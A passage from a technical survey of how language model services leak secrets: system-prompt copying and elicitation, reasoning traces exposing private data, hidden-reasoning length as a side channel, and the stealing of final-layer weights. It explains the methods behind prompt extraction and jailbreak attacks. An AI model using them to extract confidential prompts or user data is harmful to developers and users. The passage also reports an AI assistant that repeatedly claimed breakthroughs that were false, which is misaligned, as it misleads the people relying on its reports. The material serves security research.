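The researchers tried this with four commercial models and eight sets of questions, using 288,000 replies. They report the probability that a randomly chosen question shows a larger gap for a copy than for an unrelated prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability averaged 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. It was 0.5 or lower in 11 of the 128 combinations, five of which came from a set of questions that had not loaded correctly.

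For prompts that were copies, 78.6% of the gaps were positive. If the 25 questions gave independent evidence, the majority rule would detect more than 99.9% of copies, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not fully independent. In the combinations where the method fails, asking more questions can make a wrong verdict more consistent.

An owner also needs to know how often the test wrongly flags a competitor who didn't copy the prompt. The paper assumes that the gap for an unrelated prompt averages about zero. If such gaps are positive half the time, the majority rule would wrongly flag about half of all unrelated prompts. The owner could require more positive gaps, but would then miss some copies. The table shows this trade-off, calculated from the 78.6% figure and again assuming that the questions are independent.

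| Positive gaps required, out of 25 | Copies detected | Unrelated prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 11% |
| 18 | 85% | 2% |

These error rates are calculated, not measured, and related questions would probably make the real rates worse. The 99.9% detection rate is therefore not enough to support an accusation.

The test detects what a prompt does rather than its wording. The copies were all already paraphrases, and the score never fell below 0.889 even after a model completely rewrote them. But on a task with very short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the score from 0.978 to 0.547.

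Testing whether a prompt contains one particular private example is even closer to differencing, because the two possible prompts differ by a single record. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) studied this using the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) used only the text of replies, which is all that most services return.

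An outsider without a candidate prompt can still compare a service's replies with its earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) measured features of the writing in two samples of replies and compared them using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This method could tell models apart and detect subtle instructions that someone had slipped into a model's input.

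Unlike the difference between two salary totals, such a result shows only that something has changed, not what. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several possible causes, including an edited system prompt, further training, model compression, different hardware and requests sent to a faulty server. It also treats detection as a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes.

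### Checking a recovered prompt

An outsider may often not need to accumulate replies, because eliciting the system prompt directly from a model often succeeds, as *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found with commercial models. However they obtain a supposed prompt, they still have to find out whether it is real.

In some database attacks, the attacker can prove that the answer is right, as with the census blocks that have only one solution. An attacker who has a model's weights and its exact scores can do something similar for a short prompt. Skapars and colleagues report no false positives, probably because running a wrong candidate through the model almost always gives different scores.

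An attacker who has only text has to compare replies. Li and Klabjan run each candidate prompt and keep those whose replies share the most words with the originals. This can find the best available candidate, but that candidate may still be wrong. A good match also doesn't establish the exact words, since the test by Chen and colleagues identifies thorough paraphrases as copies.

Another approach is to attempt the extraction several times and check whether the results agree. Zheng and colleagues calculated a consistency score from how similar the results were, both across repeated attempts of the same kind and across different kinds. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a success, and all 41 commercial models they tested reached it. They acknowledge that for models whose real prompts are not public, the score measures agreement, not accuracy.

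Agreement between attempts helps rule out one-off inventions, since the model may well have made up a rule that appears in only one attempt. But the attempts are not independent, because they all draw on the same model. A model can give the same false account every time, for example because it learned it in training. In the same study, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of them never named the right one, however the researchers approached them.

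Agreement between attempts to recover a prompt is weaker evidence that the prompt is real if the attempts would be likely to agree on an invented one too. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a recovered prompt is real, and that attempts would agree 95% of the time if it is real and 80% of the time if the model is describing its usual habits. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the probability that the prompt is real to only about 54%.

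This is a serious problem for generic prompts. Zheng and colleagues classed only 2% of their recoveries as verbatim and 68% as weak, meaning the weak ones contained little beyond a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. A model could produce such text from its training alone. The researchers also reached these models through an API service, where a model may have no system prompt and invent one.

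Comparison with a known prompt is much better evidence. The recovered prompt for xAI's Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the one the company had published, on a scale where 1 is identical. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the similarity to text taken from the software itself was 0.94. It was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding tools with public source code. These checks show that elicitation can recover the substance of real prompts, although embedding similarity again does not show how much is missing.

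In tests with known prompts, consistency also correlated with similarity to the true prompt, at 0.94. Every test had a real prompt to find, so these results cannot show what the score would be when there is none.

Agreement on an arbitrary detail is more convincing than agreement on general principles. If several attempts produce the same unusual internal product code, and the model would repeat an invented code only 1% of the time, the same calculation raises the probability that the code is genuine from 50% to about 99%. The outsider then has good evidence for the code, but not for the text around it.

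## How much a visible reasoning trace adds

Inverters such as output2prompt work from a model's answers, and some also use its token probabilities. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) asked how much easier an attack becomes when the model's reasoning is also visible. Kaneko began to wonder about this when DeepSeek started showing its model's reasoning, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where both work.

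They measured leakage per query, which is the mutual information, in bits, between what one reply shows and the secret or outcome of interest. The more a reply leaks, the fewer replies an outsider should need.

### Measuring leakage in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the heating company example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the system prompt contains the boiler rule. Suppose also that each reply contains a clue that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the rule exists.

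Mutual information compares how often a clue and a secret occur together with how often they would do so by coincidence:

I(Z;T) = average of log₂[p(z, t) / (p(z) × p(t))]

Here Z is what the reply shows, T is the secret and p stands for probability. For the boiler rule, the calculation is:

- The rule exists and the clue points to it in 45% of cases. If the two were unrelated, this would happen in 25% of cases. The ratio is 1.8, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.85. The same figures apply when there is no rule and the clue points to none.
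- The rule exists and the clue points away from it in 5% of cases, against 25% by coincidence. The ratio is 0.2, and its logarithm is −2.32. Again, the same figures apply to the opposite mistake.
- The clue is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits.

In the earlier greeting example, each reply leaks only about 0.007 bits about which of the two candidate prompts is in use. A clue that was always right would give 1 bit, and one that was right half the time would give none.

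When a company starts showing a trace that its model was already writing, Z includes the trace as well as the answer. Leakage per query cannot fall, because an outsider can always ignore the trace. The increase depends on how much the trace contains that the answer leaves out.

### How many queries a secret requires

Kaneko and Baldwin use leakage to calculate the smallest number of queries, N, that an attacker needs. Their simple formula is

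N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept and I is the leakage per query. For a hidden prompt that could be any of K possible texts, they give a longer formula:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂K − 1) / I

If all K prompts are equally likely, the attacker starts with log₂K bits of uncertainty. The formula comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess correctly with a given amount of information. To be right with probability 1 − ε, the attacker needs at least (1 − ε) × log₂K − 1 bits, and N replies supply at most N × I bits.

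Suppose the attacker starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty and accepts a 5% chance of failure. They need at least 0.95 × 1,000 − 1 = 949 bits. If each reply leaks 0.5 bits, that takes at least about 1,900 queries. If a visible trace raises the leakage to 10 bits per reply, the minimum falls to 95. A sequence of about 67 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 1,000 bits of uncertainty. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, so 1,000 bits would cover a longer prompt.

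The simple formula gives the wrong answer in an easy case. Suppose the secret is a single bit and every reply reveals it without error, so that I = 1. One query is enough, but if the attacker accepts a failure rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives log₂(1,000), or about ten queries.

The formula also fails when replies are unreliable. With the 90% clue and independent errors, the majority of nine replies is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, but the formula gives a minimum of 19.

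The formula is wrong because it requires about ten bits of information about a secret that contains only one. Under Fano's inequality, the replies must supply the attacker's initial uncertainty minus a small allowance for error. The published proof drops the initial uncertainty and uses a limit on the allowance as the requirement.

The same expression is still a useful estimate of how many queries are enough. Kaneko and Baldwin also analyse a sequential test, in which the attacker adds up the evidence for two equally likely possibilities and stops when one is far enough ahead. On average, this test takes no more than about log₂(1/ε)/I queries.

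The formula for K prompts still holds under certain conditions. The final version of the paper, which Kaneko and Baldwin presented at NeurIPS in 2025, states the assumption that the replies are independent of one another once the secret is fixed. This assumption fits an attacker who repeats the same question better than one who chooses each question based on the last reply. For the second kind of attacker, the value of I has to be the most information that any reply could reveal at that stage. If some question makes the model print its entire system prompt, that one reply reveals all 1,000 bits, however little the earlier replies leaked.

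For large secrets, the simple formula gives a valid minimum, but one that is much too low. With 1,000 bits of uncertainty, 0.5 bits per reply and a 5% failure rate, it gives a minimum of nine queries, while the longer formula gives about 1,900. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, nevertheless applies the simple formula to secrets of many bits and uses 1.5 bits per query as a reference for high leakage. At that rate and a 5% failure rate, the simple formula would give a minimum of three queries for a 40-bit secret, while the longer formula gives 25.

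### The experiment

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 4. They studied three kinds of attack, meant to obtain a system prompt, to get a harmful reply despite the model's safety training (a jailbreak), or to recover an article they had made the model forget.

The study compared four disclosure settings, in which the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the reasoning, the answer with the model's token scores, or all three. Some attacks were adaptive and revised each request based on earlier replies. Others kept rewording the original request until one version worked. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries if it had not succeeded.

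For system prompts, the researchers drew 1,000 test examples from a public collection. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered text had a ROUGE-L similarity of at least 0.80 to the real prompt. ROUGE-L compares texts by the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between.

To estimate leakage, they trained a small language model to learn the statistical connection between what a reply showed and whether the attack had succeeded. They used three methods that tend to underestimate leakage and kept the highest estimate.

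The paper summarises the results in round numbers.

| What the attacker sees | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answer only | About 1,000 |
| Answer and token scores | About 100 |
| Answer and reasoning | A few dozen |

The researchers also plotted the number of queries against the leakage per query on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The seven models' average slopes for adaptive attacks ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. The paper describes all of these as statistically indistinguishable from −1, although one of the results for DeepSeek-R1 had a p-value of 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With three attacks on each of seven models, one such result could easily be due to chance.

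For attacks that only reworded the request, the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26. Extra leakage did little or nothing to reduce the effort these attacks required, because the attackers did not use the additional information.

According to the paper's conclusion, showing reasoning or token scores adds about 0.5 bits of leakage per query, which is large compared with what the answer alone leaks. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the leakage per query, cutting 1,000 queries to 30 takes about 33 times as much leakage. An extra half bit has that effect only if the answer alone leaks about 0.016 bits.

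The round figures of a thousand queries and a few dozen cover all three kinds of attack and are not a separate result for system prompts. The paper plots the query counts for system prompts but does not state them, though it does report that the inverse relationship held for system prompts too. The text describes the fall in the median only for jailbreaks, "from thousands of queries to tens", although no attack could use more than 2,000.

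It is also unclear which models the system-prompt test included. The description of the set-up lists only the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 models for this test, and assigns GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 to jailbreaks. However, the table of slopes gives an average over all three attacks for all seven models. If the description is right, the system-prompt results exclude DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven that its developer had trained to reason before answering.

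### Attempts until one succeeds

Most of the visible reasoning in this experiment came from GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models, which the researchers prompted to think aloud. These models do not write a separate reasoning trace of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold. For them, the experiment compared two ways of answering a question, whereas a developer deciding whether to publish a trace is choosing whether to show text that the model writes either way.

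The leakage figures measure information about a success label, which records only whether the attack worked, rather than information about the wording of the prompt. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so the figures could never reach the 10 bits per query in the worked example, even if a reply printed the whole prompt.

An attacker who combined no information from different attempts would produce much the same pattern as the experiment did. Suppose each attempt has the same small chance of making the model disclose its prompt, and the attacker can tell from the reply whether it worked. The table shows the average number of attempts and the information each reply gives about the label.

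| Chance of success per attempt | Average number of attempts | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.081 bits |
| 1 in 30 | 30 | 0.211 bits |

The number of attempts falls as the information rises, and a line through these points has a slope of about −1.2. All three searches would also need more queries than the minimum predicted by the simple formula, as every adaptive attack in the experiment did. The results are therefore consistent with the formula but do not show that it is correct.

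The experiment measured recovery by search, because each attack ended when a single reply was close enough to the real prompt. Visible reasoning helped an adaptive attacker choose the next attempt by showing how the model was responding to each one. This is a real risk of showing reasoning, but it does not resemble a database reconstruction.

As with the inverters' similarity scores, recovered text can count as a success even if it leaves out an important rule. If the recovered text matches a 400-word system prompt except for a missing 20-word rule, its ROUGE-L score is about 0.97, far above the threshold.

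To measure how much traces help recovery by accumulation, researchers could train a system like output2prompt on answers with and without their traces, and compare how its guesses improve as replies are added. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment does not measure this. MBZUAI also cautions that the experiment's leakage estimates are approximate and that real services can leak information in ways the text does not capture, such as through response times.

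### Private data in traces

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models copy material from their prompts into their reasoning. It tested models acting as personal assistants with access to a user's private data. The study used 20 invented users, each with 26 details such as name, age and health conditions. Each test gave a model one user's profile, a task such as booking a restaurant, and a question about whether to share one of the details.

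The researchers told the models to replace private details with placeholders in their reasoning, but the models almost never did. The table gives results for four of the eight reasoning models, including those with the lowest and highest leakage rates.

| Model | Traces with a placeholder | Traces with private data |
|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 0.8% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 49.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.1% | 54.6% |
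| s1.1-32B | 0.9% | 78.0% |

The researchers read 100 of the traces that contained private data and found that in about three-quarters of the leaks, the model simply recalled the data. When a question was about the user's age, for example, the model wrote down the age before considering whether to share it.

Longer reasoning put more private data in the traces, although someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that it protected the user. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while the answers' privacy score improved by about 10 points.

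Reasoning also spilled over from the trace into 5.6% of answers on average, and into 26.4% for s1. In 24.7% of cases where the researchers compared extracting the trace with extracting the prompt, the trace revealed at least one private detail that the prompt extraction had missed. The trace therefore acts as a partial copy of the prompt, which an attacker can sometimes reach when the original is better protected.

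All the models in this study were open, because companies such as OpenAI do not release raw traces. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) included two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, by prompting them to write out their steps. Across six models and 11 types of personal data, the average leakage rate was 52.3% with an ordinary request and 86.3% when the models were asked to reason step by step. For o3, it rose from 16.8% to 63.7%.

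These figures combine leaks in the steps with leaks in the final answer. The step-by-step request also asked for a different reply format, so the reasoning may not account for the whole increase. The steps were text the researchers had requested, as in most of Kaneko and Baldwin's tests. o3 refused to share its internal reasoning 35% of the time.

Hidden traces also contain personal data and credentials, such as passwords. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered 315,320 pieces of hidden reasoning from publicly posted logs and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials in that reasoning (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*).

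User data differs from a developer's instructions in ways that affect what these results imply about system prompts. In both *Leaky Thoughts* and the study by Ahrend and colleagues, the request concerned the detail that leaked, so the model had an obvious reason to write it down. Most questions to a chatbot do not concern its instructions. A model can also follow an instruction about tone or format without restating it, but it can hardly use someone's phone number without writing it. A phone number is also short enough to leak whole, while a trace that mentions one rule from a long system prompt leaves the rest hidden.

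Pooling replies from many users also affects the two kinds of secret differently. Each user's data appears only in that user's conversations, so 1,000 traces from 1,000 users contain facts about 1,000 different people, whereas a system prompt is the same for everyone. If traces quoted instructions as often as they quote personal data, pooling them could reveal much more of a system prompt than any single trace would. *Leaky Thoughts* does not show how often traces quote instructions.

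### Confidential records in a system prompt

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) is closer to the developer's situation, because the private data was in the system prompt. Otroshi Shahreza created chatbots for organisations such as hospitals and tax offices. Each system prompt contained the records of three invented people and a rule against telling the user, who was one of the three, anything about the other two. The user then tried to get another person's details.

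All four families of reasoning models in the study sometimes kept a record out of the answer but wrote it in the trace. This happened in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

With reasoning, some models leaked protected information less often in their answers but more often in the reply as a whole, which includes the reasoning trace. The table shows how often two small models revealed a protected record.

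| Model | In the answer, without reasoning | In the answer, with reasoning | In the answer or the trace, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 42% | 65% |
| Apertus 8B | 69% | 79% | 87% |

Leakage varied widely among the other models. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely revealed a record in its answers, but 50% of its replies revealed one in either the reasoning trace or the answer. For the larger of two Gemma 4 models from Google, that figure was only 3%. Reasoning therefore does not always lead to a high rate of leakage.

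One model, Olmo 3 7B Think, reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data. This is the finding most relevant to hidden instructions, and it resembles the boiler example, in which the trace mentions a rule that the answer does not need. If traces mentioned a particular rule in 32% of conversations, ten independent conversations about other subjects would have about a 98% chance of revealing it at least once.

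The 32% is the highest rate in the study and comes from a small open model. The prompts were also unusual, because they consisted largely of records and a rule about protecting them. One rule among many in a long commercial system prompt might appear in traces much less often.

Reasoning can leak information even if nobody sees the trace. Otroshi Shahreza tested whether a user could find out that someone else had a psychiatric diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people with a diagnosis and 25% of people without one. The model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so its refusals depended on what it found.

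Refusals by early query auditors revealed hidden values in the same way. If a user starts with a 50% belief that the person has such a diagnosis, a refusal raises it to 75%. Learning whether the model refused provides about 0.19 bits of information on average. Asking the same question again would add nothing, because the researcher ran the models with no randomness, so an identical request would get an identical reply.

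### The length of hidden reasoning

A developer that hides the text of a trace may still reveal how long it is. OpenAI's API reports the number of reasoning tokens, and a user of any chatbot can time the response. Length and duration are side channels, meaning by-products of a computation that carry information about it.

Researchers had already used side channels to learn about other people's conversations with language models. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes earlier work that reconstructed replies from token lengths, or inferred a reply's language from how long the model took to write it. In those cases the secret belonged to a user. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who did not co-write *Leaky Thoughts*, tested whether the length of hidden reasoning could reveal a secret in a developer's instructions. He described the results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, on 29 May 2026.

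Green planted a one-byte (eight-bit) secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He ran 80 trials, ten for each bit. The visible answers did not disclose the secret, but the amount of hidden reasoning depended on whether a bit was 0 or 1, and this was enough to recover the byte. Response times gave a very similar signal, so the method did not depend on the API's token counts.

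The byte was recovered by combining evidence from many trials, as in a database attack. Each trial provided evidence about one bit, and no single reply contained the byte. The 80 trials yielded eight bits, an average of 0.1 bits per trial, although some trials may have been unnecessary.

Green's conditions were much easier than those an outsider would normally face when trying to recover an unknown system prompt. He had chosen the secret himself, so he knew that it existed, how long it was and what form it took, and he could check the result. He also expected recovering a prompt this way to be slow.

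He tried it anyway on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own system prompts, but the attempt failed because he used their APIs, where the models have no system prompt and make one up. He reports in Cryptography Engineering that the AI system helping with the experiments repeatedly announced a breakthrough, but the results were worthless each time. The side channel could reveal a real secret, but it could not rule out that the model was reasoning about one it had made up.

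Green did not test the ChatGPT and Claude websites, and he said only that "maybe" their system prompts could be recovered. When he reported his findings to the two companies, OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and his scripts reached the company too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications in side channels but told him it might add a warning for application developers to its documentation.

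## Recovering a model's parameters from explanations and probabilities

The secrets in the experiments above were text in a model's input. A model's parameters are a far larger secret, and the clearest evidence that explanations can expose them predates chatbots. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) considered companies that want to keep a model secret but face demands to explain its decisions in areas such as medical diagnosis, hiring or criminal justice. They found that one popular type of explanation quickly reveals the model itself.

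That explanation is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the output would change if each part of the input were changed slightly on its own. For an image, software can display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the decision.

### One gradient for a linear model

Suppose a lender scores each applicant by multiplying 1,000 facts about them by secret weights and adding up the results:

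f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

If the seventh fact rises by one, the score rises by w₇, so the seventh number in the gradient is w₇. The gradient therefore lists every weight, and an applicant who receives a single gradient as an explanation has the entire model.

An applicant who receives only scores needs 1,000 of them to solve for all the weights, because each score gives one equation with 1,000 unknowns. Subtracting the scores of two applications that differ by one in the seventh fact gives w₇, much as subtracting payroll totals reveals a salary. But this finds only one weight at a time, while the gradient gives all 1,000 at once.

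### Isolating one hidden unit

Most modern models are not linear. Milli and colleagues therefore analysed a small neural network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = sum over all units of wᵢ × max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Here Aᵢ is unit i's list of d weights, and Aᵢ·x is the sum of each weight times its matching input. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and contributes to the output; otherwise it is off and contributes nothing. This on-off rule is a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit.

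The gradient at any input is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on. Suppose a network has three inputs and three units, and the units' values of wᵢAᵢ are (2, 1, 0), (−1, 3, 1) and (4, 0, 2). With all three units on, the gradient is (5, 4, 3). If a small change to the input switches off only the last unit, the gradient becomes (1, 4, 1). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (4, 0, 2), the last unit's wᵢAᵢ.

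This is a differencing attack in which hidden units take the place of people. The inputs must be close together so that only one unit is likely to switch between them. The outsider can't tell from the subtraction whether the unit switched on or off, so the sign of its contribution is still unknown. A second step uses the network's ordinary outputs to determine the signs.

Finding all the units this way takes on the order of h log h queries. The logarithm comes from the search for the point where each unit switches. With ordinary outputs alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to dh, because the network has dh + h parameters and each output supplies one number. For a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 units, ignoring constant factors, gradients reduce the number of queries from about 100,000 to a few hundred. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the queries needed with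 outputs alone, but not with gradients, because each gradient also becomes twice as long.

The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer in which no unit's list of weights is a combination of the other units' lists. Under those conditions, the outsider gets a network that gives the same output as the original for every input.

### Tests on image classifiers

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a new model to match the original's outputs and gradients, and compared it with one trained to match only the outputs. They used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour pictures in ten categories). The convolutional network in the table is a common design for recognising images.

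| Images | Original model | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One layer | 1 | 784 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

The figure of 784 is one query for each pixel in an MNIST image, as the linear example would predict. Gradients helped less with more complex models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image networks, they cut the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 network to copy VGG11.

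Copying the digit classifier did not require realistic images. With random noise as the input, a copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries without them. Averaging each gradient over nearby inputs, which produces a cleaner saliency map, gave practically no protection.

These experiments measured how accurately the copies classified images, not whether their weights matched the originals. They show that a model's function can be recovered, while the linear example and the proof deal more directly with its parameters.

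### The final layer of a language model

Chatbots do not return gradients. For some models, an outsider can estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly and watching the output, but a language model's input consists of whole tokens, which cannot be changed slightly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why earlier attacks do not work on commercial language models, which are also far larger and have more complicated components. The researchers instead worked backwards from the output and recovered the final layer.

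That layer is W, the table of weights that turns the hidden state into token scores. The redundancy that PILS used to recover prompts also reveals the model's width, the number of values in the hidden state.

Suppose a tiny model has a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of four tokens with scores a, b, a + b and a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
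| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 0 |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. An outsider who sees only the scores can discover this, and will find that every further prompt also gives a mixture of the first two lists. The rank is the size of the largest group of lists in which none is a mixture of the others. Here it is two, the same as the model's width. In a model with a width of 2,048, the rank normally stops rising after 2,048 lists, even if each list has 100,000 scores.

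Computers round their numbers, so real lists never fit such mixtures perfectly. The researchers therefore measured how much the lists varied in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation fell almost to zero. This gave the width to within one for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 directions at its normal precision.

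The researchers also used these lists to recover W, but only multiplied by an unknown matrix, because different combinations of W and the hidden state can produce the same scores. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state and halving every weight in W would leave all the scores unchanged. W is also a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total.

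With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

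OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the final layers of the last three models.

No single reply contains the width, so the outsider has to combine many replies to recover it. The conditions that make database reconstruction possible also hold here: W stays fixed until the developer changes the model, the outsider knows the equation that links W to the scores, and the errors are small.

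Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered much the same weakness and point out that one person could do the initial work and share it with any number of others. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. From this they inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters at a time. Each step of that inference is less certain than the last, and the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model used only some of them for each token.

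Finlayson and colleagues also found that the set of score lists a model can produce identifies that model. If the scores change while this set stays the same, the developer has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. The researchers regard the leak as partly a benefit because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes.

### The providers' response and later work

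Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer support the specific queries the 2024 attack used.

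Learning more about the final layer is possible in principle but very expensive. Most language models adjust the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and finding the ellipse's exact shape would remove much of the uncertainty about W. But the number of outputs needed grows with the square of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) estimate that, at September 2025 prices, these outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the ellipse for the largest model would then take thousands of years of computing with their method, based on a rough extrapolation from small cases.

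Even a perfect fit could not recover the hidden state's original orientation, however much output it used. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that rotating the hidden state and making the opposite change to W leaves every score the same.

The layers below are a more serious obstacle. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the final layer, and Khilar argues that this is a problem of identifiability rather than a missing technique. A developer could add two identical units to a hidden layer, then add one's output and subtract the other's so that they always cancel. The wider network has different parameters but gives the same answer to every question, so no outsider can tell it from the original.

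In one of Khilar's toy models, the inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions, so 87.5% of the degrees of freedom in one set of 2,048 weights had no effect on any output. A commercial model probably uses its weights more fully, and Khilar leaves open how far the result extends to realistic designs.

### Does reasoning text play the part of a gradient?

A reasoning trace and a gradient are both explanations, but they constrain the parameters very differently. A gradient is calculated directly from the weights, and in the lender's model each number in the gradient is a weight. In a trace, the choice of each token depends on every layer of the network at once. Unlike a correctly calculated gradient, a trace may also describe the decision wrongly.

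Sampling also discards most of the numerical detail. An API that returns log-probabilities gives a token's probability to several decimal places in one reply. An outsider who sees only text has to count repeated replies, as in the greeting example, and needs about 250,000 of them to estimate a 50% chance with a typical error of a tenth of a percentage point. Those replies cover only one token after one prompt, while finding a model's width takes thousands of scores for thousands of prompts.

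Rough probability estimates are enough for some purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated probabilities from up to 16 samples of each continuation and used them in a statistical test of where a model came from. The test could tolerate large errors because it needed only an approximate ranking.

A visible trace does little to solve this problem. It gives the outsider more text, but two traces from the same prompt soon diverge, so the outsider rarely sees later tokens sampled more than once after the same preceding text.

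Even with enough text to determine a model's weights, an attacker might not be able to compute them. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 15 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains up to 112 billion bits, so recovering an arbitrary set of weights would take at least 7.5 billion tokens. Real text is predictable, so each token would supply far fewer bits, but a widely used service could still produce enough text to meet such a minimum.

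A puzzle called noisy parity illustrates the difference. Someone chooses a secret group of positions in a string of zeros and ones. For each random string, they report whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some reports are wrong. Enough reports determine the group, but nobody knows a fast way to find it, and most theorists believe none exists.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that even a very simple language model can contain this puzzle. They arrange a model's scores in a grid, with a row for each possible beginning of a text and columns for what might follow. In real language models, a grid of low rank approximates these scores fairly well. Learning such a model from random samples of its text is believed to be impractical even when the rank is two. But they proved that if the learner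 can choose the beginnings and see the scores for the next token, the time needed grows at a manageable rate.

They ran a simplified version on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and the copy produced readable but odd sentences. Their proof assumes that the approximation improves faster with rank than it does in real models, so it does not show that the method would work on a commercial model.

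The learner with scores can also choose how each text begins, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing scores. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that a learner who can choose the beginnings can copy a more restricted class of models from sampled text, without scores. This class includes hidden Markov models, an early type of language model. Both proofs show how to produce a model that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the original, but not how to recover the original's weights.

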